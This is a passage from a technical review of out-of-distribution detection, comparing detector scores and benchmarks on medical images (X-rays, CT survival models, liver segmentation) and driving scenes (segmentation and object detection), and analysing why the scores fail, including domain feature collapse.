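CLASP and the simpler Mahalanobis score are both nearly perfect on photographs and children's X-rays. On other findings, even the better of the two models would have to flag 85% of ordinary X-rays to catch 95% of the outliers. Both models' pretraining data may well have included many of these findings, which should have made the task easier. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern six years earlier, although the AUROC for unseen findings is now somewhat above chance.

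CLASP's text component helped more on tumour slides. With UniMedCLIP, it raised the near-OOD AUROC on MIDOG from 80.5% to 87.5%, but with BioMedCLIP, it lowered the AUROC from 73.0% to 70.6%. Islam and colleagues do not report separate results for the two sets in which only the tumour type changes.

Their results for unseen disease were very different on brain MRI. CLASP separated healthy brains from brains with gliomas, a type of tumour, with an AUROC of at least 99.97% on both models. But the healthy scans come from OASIS-3 and the tumour scans from another collection, BraTS, so CLASP could succeed by detecting differences between the collections. This is plausible because Gutbrod and colleagues found that MDSEns reached 100.0% on OASIS-3 scans from a scanner absent from the training data, with no new disease involved. A fairer test would compare healthy and tumour scans from the same hospital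 and scanner.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* presents TRUECAM, which changes how a classifier of lung cancer slides handles uncertainty. Its best version reached an AUROC of 96.0% on a set of outlier slides assembled by its developers. When 90% of the slides it flagged were true outliers, it caught 91.9% of all the outliers in the set. The share of true outliers among slides flagged by the ordinary classifier never reached 90%. A slide can be an outlier because of its tissue, its scanner or its patient group, and these overall figures do not show which kinds the detector found.

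Some developers concentrate on the narrower task of detecting visible artefacts. *DIsoN* (2025) includes tests on artefacts such as a ruler in a photograph of skin or text on a breast ultrasound image. Images with these artefacts resemble the wrongly prepared images in the 2020 study, and a hospital can collect examples in advance.

### CT settings and survival prediction

The studies so far assume that an unfamiliar image is also a risky one. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on models that predict how long cancer patients will survive or stay free of a recurrence. These models estimate a patient's risk over eight time intervals instead of choosing a diagnosis, so the results do not apply directly to classifiers.

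Zhao and colleagues used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017. They split the scans by four settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For slice thickness, for example, they trained on 2 mm scans and used 2.5 mm scans as outliers. The models predicted four outcomes (overall survival, and survival without a local, regional or distant recurrence), with one model for each combination of setting and outcome, or 16 in total. Each model's test set had 100 patients scanned with the usual setting and 100 with the changed one.

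Accuracy here is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of risk. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy fell in all 16 cases, by 0.001 to 0.30. For overall survival, the largest fall was 0.06.

The standard scores did not detect the change. For overall survival, AUROC averaged over the four settings was 41.4% for energy and 49.7% for MSP. Energy fails because higher logits here mean higher predicted risk. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes those intervals' logits far below zero. The model tends to predict a higher risk on scans with changed settings, which moves the logits back towards zero. With three intervals, an ordinary scan might have the logits (−4, −3, −2) and a changed one (−2, −1.5, −1). Their energies are 1.59 and 0.32, so the changed scan looks more familiar.

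Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative called HazardDev. The hazard in an interval is the probability of the event (a death or a recurrence) among patients who have reached that interval without one. HazardDev subtracts the average hazard in the training data from the patient's predicted hazard and adds up the differences across intervals. It had an average AUROC of 58.7% for overall survival.

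As defined, HazardDev is a weak measure of unfamiliarity. The training average is the same for everyone, so the score just ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. It would flag a very sick patient with an ordinary scan and miss an unfamiliar scan with a low predicted risk. If the patients scanned with changed settings were sicker, the score would also rise for reasons unrelated to the scanner.

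HazardDev's detection performance was only weakly correlated with harm, measured as the fall in the C-index. Across the 16 combinations, the Pearson correlation was 0.258 and the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was 0.050. Four of the combinations show the range.

| Outcome | Changed setting | C-index, usual setting | C-index, changed setting | HazardDev AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
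| Overall survival | Pixel spacing | 0.72 | 0.67 | 60.4% |
| No regional recurrence | Pixel spacing | 0.80 | 0.77 | 60.6% |
| No regional recurrence | Slice thickness | 0.74 | 0.58 | 52.3% |
| No distant recurrence | Exposure time | 0.89 | 0.59 | 64.6% |

For regional recurrence, changing the slice thickness did much more damage than changing the pixel spacing but was harder to detect. For distant recurrence, the most damaging change was also among the easiest to detect.

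Chance could have affected these figures considerably. With 16 independent points, a correlation of 0.258 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.67, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate link. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, or about six in a typical group of 100, and a C-index based on so few events is unreliable. The scans also came from ordinary treatment over 12 years, so patients scanned with different settings may have differed in other ways.

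A hospital could catch these particular shifts without a detector. Every scan file records the CT settings, so a program could compare them with those in the training data before processing the image. This check would find every changed setting, but it would not show which changes are harmful.

### Scans from routine care

Predicting the mistakes of a model that a hospital already uses is a closer test of a score's clinical value. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tests whether OOD scores predict the failures of a program that outlines the liver in CT scans at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center. Detecting a change of scanner therefore doesn't improve a score's result unless the change makes the program fail.

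The researchers started with 17,911 scans of 919 patients from the second half of 2024. They sampled 400 of these patients for tuning and testing, with one scan each. They then added 100 patients from an external database, where both the patients and the scans differed clearly from those in the tuning set. This test data is closer to a hospital's normal intake of patients than a benchmark in which every outlier comes from a separate dataset.

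The researchers selected the scans before running any detector on them. They kept only those whose file description named the liver, then removed scans that had the wrong orientation, were unsuitable for diagnosis or showed only part of the organ. This left 1,890 scans, about one in nine of the original set. Many of the discarded scans would count as wrongly prepared inputs in the 2020 scheme, so the study measures performance for a hospital that already filters out such scans by other means.

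## Do the results hold in driving?

Scores designed to judge a whole photograph work poorly on street scenes. In photographs of roads, the simplest scores miss most unfamiliar objects and raise many false alarms. Methods trained on examples of outliers do much better, but their results differ widely between test sets. An object detector can also overlook an unfamiliar object, in which case there is no detection to score.

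### Scoring pixels instead of images

A photograph of a sofa lying on a road also contains tarmac, cars and buildings like those in the training data, so a single score for the image would mostly reflect these familiar parts. Much driving research therefore uses semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual training set, Cityscapes, contains street photographs from European cities labelled with 19 classes, and the network has to assign one of these classes to the sofa's pixels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that confidently labels a tiger as a person.

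Output-based scores such as MSP, the maximum logit and energy need no change, because the network computes a set of logits for each pixel. Applying one of these scores to each set gives a map with one score per pixel.

Distance-based scores are harder to adapt. The network computes its features on a grid coarser than the image, so each feature vector describes a patch whose pixels may belong to several classes. For their nearest-neighbour score, Blum and colleagues compared each patch with stored patches from the training images, ignoring the classes, and enlarged the resulting map to the image's size. They used only one layer of the network because even that required more than 10,000 searches per image. A Mahalanobis score needs a class for each training vector, but a patch that straddles a kerb has no single class. They therefore tried a normalising flow, a network that learns how common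 each kind of feature vector is without using classes.

Unfamiliar objects usually cover few pixels, which makes AUROC misleading. In one set of road photographs described below, obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area and clear road covers 39%. A detector that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels and flagged 1% of the road pixels would have an AUROC of at least 94%, yet more than three quarters of the pixels it flagged would be clear road.

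Driving benchmarks therefore rely mainly on AUPR, with outlier pixels as the positive class. They also report a false-alarm rate, which in this section means the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outlier pixels.

### Simulated objects and held-out classes

Hendrycks and colleagues built two test sets in 2019. For StreetHazards, they placed 250 three-dimensional models, such as bathtubs, elephants and helicopters, in the towns of a driving simulator. The simulator lights each object correctly, but the object's size and location are not always realistic. The network learned 12 classes in three towns, and the test used two other towns.

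BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs. Its training data excludes every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train, and its test set contains 810 such images. These objects appear in natural places, but there are only three kinds, and a real car's software would be trained to recognize all of them.

| Test set | Score | AUROC | AUPR | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | MSP | 87.7% | 6.6% | 33.7% |
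| StreetHazards | Maximum logit | 89.3% | 10.6% | 26.5% |
| BDD-Anomaly | MSP | 87.7% | 3.7% | 24.5% |
| BDD-Anomaly | Maximum logit | 92.6% | 5.4% | 14.0% |

An AUROC of 92.6% would count as excellent on the rough scale for whole images, but the matching AUPR is only 5.4%. Outliers cover about 0.8% of the average BDD-Anomaly image, so that AUPR is still several times better than guessing.

Both scores raise many false alarms along the boundaries between objects, though the maximum logit raises fewer. Suppose a pixel in the middle of the road has a "road" logit of 9 and a "pavement" logit of 1, while a pixel on the kerb has 9 for both. The top probability drops from almost 1 to 0.5, so MSP flags the kerb. The maximum logit stays at 9, and energy changes only from −9.0 to −9.7, which makes the kerb look slightly more familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that predictions shift from one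 class to the next in this way at real boundaries. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the image, and treated poorly reconstructed areas as unfamiliar. This avoided the boundary problem but had an AUROC of only 66.1% on StreetHazards and 64.0% on BDD-Anomaly.

### Pasted and photographed objects

Fishyscapes tests whether results on artificial images hold for real ones. Its Static set has 1,000 hidden test images, made by pasting objects such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes into Cityscapes photographs. The Web set does the same with new objects from the internet, with updates planned every three months. The third set uses real photographs from LostAndFound, which show small hazards on German streets and were taken with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes.

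The table gives the AUPR, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Score | Static (pasted) | Web, March 2019 (pasted) | Web, June 2019 (pasted) | LostAndFound (photographed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.5% (95.0%) | 2.6% (95.0%) | 2.8% (95.0%) | 0.3% (95.0%) |
| MSP | 12.9% (39.8%) | 17.7% (33.6%) | 17.8% (38.1%) | 1.8% (44.8%) |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.0% (20.2%) | 50.4% (13.7%) | 36.5% (33.1%) | 3.5% (30.0%) |
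| Normalising flows, several layers | 62.1% (17.4%) | 78.9% (9.3%) | 41.9% (47.1%) | 4.3% (47.2%) |
| Dirichlet network | 31.3% (84.6%) | 27.7% (93.6%) | 43.6% (78.2%) | 34.3% (47.4%) |

AUPR falls sharply for the first three scores on the photographed hazards, partly because outlier pixels are much rarer there. The false-alarm rate, which does not depend on how rare they are, rose only from 39.8% to 44.8% for MSP, but from 17.4% to 47.2% for the normalising flows. The photographs also show smaller objects and different places, such as industrial areas and large car parks, so pasting is not the only difference between the two sets of images.

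The two Web sets give clearer evidence about the effect of pasting. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues made the pasted objects more realistic, for example by adding motion blur and matching colours better. The share of outlier pixels hardly changed and MSP's AUPR stayed the same, but the AUPR of the normalising flows fell by almost half. The change in objects may have contributed, but the flows had probably been detecting traces of the pasting as well as the objects.

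Results on pasted objects also poorly predicted which method would do best on photographs. The Dirichlet network, trained with a loss meant to separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, had half the AUPR of the normalising flows on Static but eight times theirs on LostAndFound. This training lowered its segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 70.5%.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan: counting objects

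Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, used only photographs and kept the test labels private. The benchmark has two tracks:

- The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the internet, each with at least one object outside the Cityscapes classes, such as an animal or an unusual vehicle. The objects can be anywhere and cover from 0.5% to 40% of the image.
- The obstacle track has 327 photographs of roads in Switzerland and Germany, with objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps that the researchers had mostly put there themselves. Only the road area counts, and any object on it is an obstacle, whether or not the network knows its class.

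Pixel measures give large objects too much weight. If a scene contains a truck of 10,000 pixels and nine boxes of 100 pixels each, a detector that finds only the truck catches 92% of the outlier pixels but only one of the ten objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted connected regions. The required overlap between a flagged region and an object ranges from 25% in the loosest version of the count to 75% in the strictest. The table uses the loosest. A flagged region is false if at most a quarter of its area lies on a real outlier.

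| Track | Method | AUPR | False-alarm rate | Objects missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | MSP | 28.0% | 72.0% | 204 of 262 | 681 |
| Anomaly | ODIN | 33.1% | 71.7% | 181 of 262 | 924 |
| Anomaly | Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 87.0% | 206 of 262 | 1,433 |
| Anomaly | Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85 of 262 | 413 |
| Obstacle | MSP | 15.7% | 16.6% | 255 of 388 | 1,494 |
| Obstacle | ODIN | 21.2% | 15.4% | 260 of 388 | 1,072 |
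| Obstacle | Mahalanobis | 20.9% | 13.1% | 293 of 388 | 1,101 |
| Obstacle | Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 of 388 | 151 |

The three scores from image classification missed between 66% and 79% of the objects, depending on the score and the track. On the obstacle track, MSP also produced between four and five false regions per photograph. Maximised entropy, a form of outlier exposure, did much better but still missed about a third of the objects.

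These counts are probably optimistic, because the benchmark uses the test labels to choose each method's threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) points out that developers rarely have enough labelled outliers to do this for a real system. Some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, which the benchmark does not show.

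All the methods did worse on small objects. The average LostAndFound obstacle covers 0.08% of the image, which is a square about 40 pixels wide in a two-megapixel photograph. On the obstacle track, the benchmark discards any flagged region of fewer than 50 pixels, a limit based on the smallest labelled obstacle. The results therefore don't cover distant obstacles that appear smaller than about seven by seven pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that this rule gives no credit for detecting very small objects and ignores small, scattered false alarms.

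### Later pixel-level results

Shoeb and colleagues compiled results from many later methods on the obstacle track and on LostAndFound without its images of children and bicycles, which are known classes. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed objects and falsely flagged regions, and is averaged over several overlap requirements. It is 100% if the method finds every object and flags nothing else.

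| Method | Trained on outliers? | Obstacle track: AUPR | False-alarm rate | F1 | LostAndFound: AUPR | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 10.3% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% | 0.3% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 4.5% | 44.4% |
| RbA | Yes | 95.1% | 0.1% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 22.6% | 59.3% |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4% | 0.1% | 43.3% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 46.5% |
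| LR | Yes | 92.0% | 0.2% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% | 72.6% |

RbA works with Mask2Former, a network that divides the image into regions and assigns each a class. RbA flags pixels that score low for every known class. PixOOD models the features of each known class using DINOv2. UEM adds a separate module to detect outliers, so the original segmentation stays unchanged.

RbA has the highest AUPR on the obstacle track, at 95.1%, but its F1 is only 57.4%. A method can therefore have high pixel-level scores and still miss many objects or mark many false regions. RbA's false-alarm rate also rises from 0.1% on the obstacle track to 22.6% on LostAndFound.

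LR has the best F1 on both test sets but a false-alarm rate of 100% on LostAndFound. LR uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines whole objects but only at locations given in a prompt, so it can miss an obstacle that no prompt points to. This probably explains the 100%, since a threshold low enough to catch the obstacle's unscored pixels would also flag the whole road.

Training on outliers explains much of the progress. Shoeb and colleagues tested it on one DINOv2-based network, using objects from the COCO photo collection as sample outliers. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network's probabilities are spread across classes. Its AUPR rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound, while segmentation accuracy on the known classes fell by about two points.

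However, one method trained on outliers did badly. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) introduced PEBAL, which applies an energy-based score to each pixel and trains on pasted outliers. Its AUPR on the obstacle track was 5.0%, lower than MSP's.

Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing test sets saturated and too simple, with few objects that move or are partly hidden. Many of the best methods also use networks too large to run in real time in a car. The researchers call for data from several sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes Spotting the Unexpected, a dataset that labels individual anomalies in three-dimensional traffic scenes.

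### Objects that never get a box

A segmentation network scores every pixel, so it cannot skip an obstacle completely. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises. During training, it learns to treat anything without a label as background, even a sofa or an animal. If the detector draws no box around an obstacle, a score that sorts boxes into familiar and unfamiliar cannot flag it.

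VOS, which trains on artificial outliers in feature space, has this limitation, and its AUROC in the earlier experiment did not account for unknown objects that the detector missed. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) retrained VOS on street photographs and counted the unknown objects it missed. It found 16 of the 557 objects in the obstacle photographs.

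Their own method, SynOE-OD, trains the detector to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects:

1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street. The final list has 90.
2. Use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace known objects in street photographs with these or to add them to empty stretches of road.
3. Check each result with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. It corrects the new object's box, and the program discards the box if there is no object. If the generator has replaced a car with another car, the program restores the original.
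4. Fine-tune an ordinary detector on the edited photographs, with one extra class for all unfamiliar objects.

The next table compares detectors trained on the same street photographs, with synthetic objects added only for SynOE-OD. Every box from the ordinary detector counts as a detection of an unknown object, whatever class the detector assigned to it.

| Test set | Method | Objects found | Objects missed | False boxes |
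|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle photographs | Ordinary detector | 142 | 415 | 144 |
| Obstacle photographs | VOS | 16 | 541 | 17 |
| Obstacle photographs | SynOE-OD | 474 | 83 | 471 |
| Anomaly photographs | Ordinary detector | 445 | 286 | 6,772 |
| Anomaly photographs | VOS | 291 | 440 | 2,359 |
| Anomaly photographs | SynOE-OD | 419 | 312 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | Ordinary detector | 553 | 1,375 | 3,932 |
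| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 | 1,594 | 921 |
| LostAndFound | SynOE-OD | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 |

SynOE-OD found 85% of the objects in the obstacle photographs, 65% in LostAndFound and 57% in the anomaly photographs. In the obstacle photographs, it also produced almost one false box for every object it found. The anomaly photographs include dense groups, such as flocks of sheep, whereas each training image had at most three synthetic outliers.

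Larger versions of SynOE-OD set new records on OoDIS, a benchmark that tests whether a method finds each unfamiliar object separately. Methods are scored by average precision, which corresponds to AUPR for boxes. Averaged over ten overlap requirements between 50% and 95%, SynOE-OD's best scores were 57.6% on the obstacle photographs (previously 48.5%), 29.4% on the anomaly photographs (previously 22.7%) and 39.2% on Fishyscapes (previously 22.7%). When a box needs only 50% overlap, the best scores are 87.5%, 37.3% and 55.8%, so much of the remaining error on the obstacle photographs comes from imprecise boxes. On the other two sets, scores are far below 100% even with this looser requirement.

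ChatGPT had proposed the synthetic objects without seeing the test sets, but 20 of the 90 kinds also appear in them. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained two of the detectors. Average precision fell most on LostAndFound, from 29.2% to 25.6%, for a detector based on Grounding DINO. Removing 20 kinds that appear in no test set instead lowered it to 25.1%, so the detector had benefited more from the variety of objects than from seeing the test objects in advance.

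Accurate labels mattered too. The generator had redrawn 1,307 cars as other cars, and restoring the originals raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. With the extra class, the detectors' overall scores on known objects fell by at most about two points, but one detector's score on bicycles fell by 3.5 points.

### Weather, night and new places

A car can also fail on familiar objects. Hodge and colleagues give the example of fog or rain that is heavier than the car's designers expected. The driving benchmarks contain little direct evidence about such conditions. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra photographs taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the photographs differ so much from the training data. The main obstacle track contains some night and snow scenes, though. All their methods did badly on another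 dataset of small obstacles, which has deliberately difficult conditions such as poor light.

LostAndFound comes from the same country and camera set-up as Cityscapes, while the obstacle track has more varied road surfaces, light and weather. The Mahalanobis score's AUPR was 55.0% on LostAndFound and 20.9% on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in conditions, but obstacles also make up a smaller share of the scored pixels on the obstacle track (0.3% against 0.8%), which lowers AUPR by itself. The false-alarm rate was nearly the same on both sets, at 12.9% and 13.1%, so the new conditions may have done less harm than the AUPR suggests.

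Blum and colleagues found many false alarms in LostAndFound scenes that looked different from Cityscapes. The segmentation network also made classification errors in such scenes. A benchmark for unknown objects counts these alarms as mistakes, but some of them would have been useful warnings that the network was misclassifying parts of the street. The same conflict arises in full-spectrum testing.

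Training data that matches the test setting can help. Ilyas and colleagues first trained on NuImages, another collection of street photographs, and then added images from Cityscapes. Average precision on LostAndFound rose by 3.3 and 4.3 points for two detectors but fell by 1.3 points for the third. Adding photographs from BDD100K, which matches none of the test sets, raised the first two detectors' scores by only about one more point.

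### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict directly whether a detector had missed a person. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on COCO's everyday photographs and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They fitted three OOD scores to the detector's features, using only images in which it had found every person.

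The OOD scores did little better than chance at this task on ordinary photographs. The AUROC was 54.3% for nearest neighbours, 53.3% for ViM and 52.5% for GRAM, which compares correlations between features. A person can be small, partly hidden or in an unusual pose without making the photograph unfamiliar.

Their own method, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network and the predecessor of DINOv2. It learns from safe and unsafe examples to convert each network's features into a short vector. The two vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone, and a large angle between them triggers a warning. KGFP reached an AUROC of 92.9%.

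YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people when it processed every image. With a threshold set to flag 5% of safe images, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, and at most 65.5% in those that the OOD scores accepted. KGFP had the advantage of training on examples of failures, but a simpler network that used DINO features and the same labels reached only 69.1%. Part of KGFP's gain probably comes from rejecting crowded images, where YOLOv8 is more likely to miss at least one person, and a car in a crowded street would still need a way to respond.

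The improvement was much smaller in bad weather. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, KGFP raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for nearest neighbours, using the same threshold. YOLOv8 therefore still missed more than a quarter of the people in the images that KGFP accepted as safe. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image as well, but its detailed results average 34.2% across six kinds, including cartoons and tattoos. None of these tests used driving footage, and running DINO alongside the detector adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

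## Why do the scores fail?

The same scores fail on photographs, medical images and street scenes, so the cause is probably not specific to any one dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to what the scores measure. An output-based score measures the uncertainty in the classifier's prediction among the known classes. A distance-based score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no small change to the formulas can turn either score into that probability.

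A score can still be useful if it usually rises and falls with that probability. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often the score fails to do so, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Confident outliers and ambiguous known images

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. To do this, it only had to learn what separates cats from two kinds of vehicle, and dogs differ from the vehicles in much the same way. The features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cat images, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network would still label a dog "cat", even if one could say that it had learned the class "animal", which includes dogs.

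Output-based scores also have this problem, because the network computes the logits from the same features. In a second experiment, a small network was trained on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

Larger networks make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the outlier sets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and softmax entropy. All four scores did about as badly as guessing on the "striped" class of Textures, but that class includes zebras, which ImageNet-1K networks are right to recognise, so the result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems.

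Known images can also look unfamiliar. If a photograph shows a dog next to a tennis ball, for example, the classifier may divide its probability between the two classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs in ImageNet-1K. The networks were much less certain about them than about other ID images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

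Error rates were also high on text, in tests of BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the test sentences came from image captions instead of the original mixture of sources, every output-based score accepted at least 95% of them. But the captions use the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and a user may want them to be accepted.

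### Missing information and misused information

A distance-based score can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses that information poorly. To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to tell ID features from outlier features using examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. They then tested the oracle on new images from the same datasets.

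They also gave the Mahalanobis score some help. A principal component analysis of the ID and outlier features together finds the directions in which they vary most. Li and colleagues kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. The score's total error then splits into three parts:

100% − A_Maha = (100% − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_Maha) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

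The Mahalanobis score's error can be split into three parts. The first is the error that remains even for the oracle, which Li and colleagues attribute to missing information. The second comes from irrelevant directions that add noise to the distance, and the third is the remainder. If the AUROC were 75% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score, 87% with selected directions and 92% for the oracle, the 25 points of error would split into 8 from missing information, 12 from irrelevant directions and a remainder of 5.

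On two ResNets and two vision transformers, selecting directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. Much of the error therefore came from poor use of information that the features contained.

Without outliers, though, a developer cannot know which directions to keep. On the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only ID data, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

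Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, but their experiment does not prove this. A linear classifier can miss a difference that another method would find. Suppose ID inputs have a single feature with values between −1 and 1, and half the outliers have the value −3 and the other half 3. No linear classifier does better than an AUROC of 50%, but the distance from zero separates the groups perfectly. The oracle also uses only the last layer's features. Earlier layers can retain information that the last one has lost, as the multi-layer scores showed on medical images.

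### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

The network that confused dogs with cats lacked the information to tell them apart because its training classes did not require it. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this problem is worse when all the training images are of one kind, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. They call it domain-sensitivity collapse.

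All tissue slides share a general look, which cannot help a classifier tell one tissue type from another. The training loss therefore doesn't reward the network for preserving information about that look, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, discourages it. Yang and colleagues prove that the best solution for a simple linear classifier can ignore every direction unrelated to the class. For deep networks, they rely on measurements and known tendencies such as neural collapse.

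Their analysis splits the covariance of the training features into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

Σ_between describes how the class means differ from one another, and Σ_within describes how images differ from their own class mean. With C classes, the means can vary in at most C − 1 directions. If training shrinks the differences within classes, nearly all the remaining variation lies in those few directions.

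Take two equally common tissue types and two features, one that separates the types and one that records colour. The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 0.04 and 0.01. The variances of the two features are then:

| | Tissue feature | Colour feature |
|---|---|---|
| Between classes | 4 | 0 |
| Within classes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Total | 4.04 | 0.01 |

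The tissue feature accounts for 99.8% of the variation. A satellite picture with features (2, 1) matches the first tissue type exactly, but its colour is ten standard deviations from normal. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/0.01 = 100, so the picture is easy to flag.

If further training makes the colour feature 100 times smaller for every image, the satellite picture moves to (2, 0.01). It is then only 0.01 from the class mean, while a typical slide is about 0.2 away because of the tissue feature, so a nearest-neighbour score would miss it. The squared Mahalanobis distance is still 100 in principle, because the variance of the colour feature has also shrunk, to 0.000001. But programs often add a small constant to the variances to invert the covariance matrix reliably. With a constant of 0.001, the squared distance drops to about 0.1, and the satellite picture looks like a slide. If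 the network discards colour altogether, no score computed from these features can recover it.

Yang and colleagues measure the collapse by the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the variation is spread. In the two-feature example it is 1.02 before the further training. They trained ResNet-50s, which have 2,048 features, on eight datasets, each showing one kind of image. On six of them, including tissue slides, satellite pictures and food, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of classes; for colon slides with six classes, it was 5.2. It was far higher for photographs of rubbish (79) and rocks (308), which vary more within each class.

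The proposed repair, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen copy of DINOv2 as a "teacher":

1. Compute the teacher's features for each training image.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means, which leaves mostly variation within classes.
3. Train the classifier as usual, but add a small network that has to predict the direction of this remainder from the classifier's features.
4. Discard the teacher and the small network after training.

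The classifier therefore has to retain variation that its class labels do not require, without ever training on a foreign image.

For each dataset, the team held back about a third of the classes to test unfamiliar objects of the same kind. The foreign images included digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and chest X-rays. The table gives false-alarm rates, meaning the share of ordinary images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, averaged over the eight datasets. (The paper calls this FPR@95.)

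| Network | Score | Foreign images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | MSP | 42.2% | 66.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | Nearest neighbours | 22.7% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | Mahalanobis | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
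| DINOv2, frozen | Mahalanobis | 1.09% | 81.21% |

The two DINOv2 rows are the clearest evidence, because they start from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning that network on one kind of image raised its false-alarm rate for foreign images from about 1% to 22%. The frozen network has the opposite weakness. Its features easily separate a tissue slide from a street scene, but not a known tissue type from a held-out one. On colon slides, catching 95% of the held-out images would have meant flagging every ordinary image.

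Teacher guidance helped with both kinds of outlier, though perhaps by less than the reported averages. The paper's results for individual datasets imply that the Mahalanobis false-alarm rate fell by about 7 points for foreign images and 5 for held-out classes, not the 12 and 11 in the table. Classification accuracy rose on five datasets but fell by four points on photographs of yoga poses. Even with teacher guidance, every score had a false-alarm rate of nearly 60% or more on held-out classes, a problem Yang and colleagues describe as largely unsolved.

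The collapse is well measured, but it is less certain that it is the main cause of failure. The Mahalanobis false-alarm rate on foreign images was only 3.7% for kidney tissue, where the collapse was severe, but 46.5% for rocks, where there was hardly any collapse. The rock classifier had only about 1,200 training images, so other weaknesses may have mattered more. In 38 of 40 ordinary training runs, foreign images also differed from ID images, though weakly, in the directions that training had suppressed.

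In an earlier paper from the same group, *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger claim that features retain no information about the kind of image if training keeps only the minimum needed to predict the class. They give the example of a classifier that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because colour never mattered in training. The proof assumes perfect compression, which they accept may not occur in practice. To address the problem, they use two detectors in sequence. A frozen DINOv2 network first rejects foreign images, and a score based on the trained classifier then detects unknown classes among the rest.

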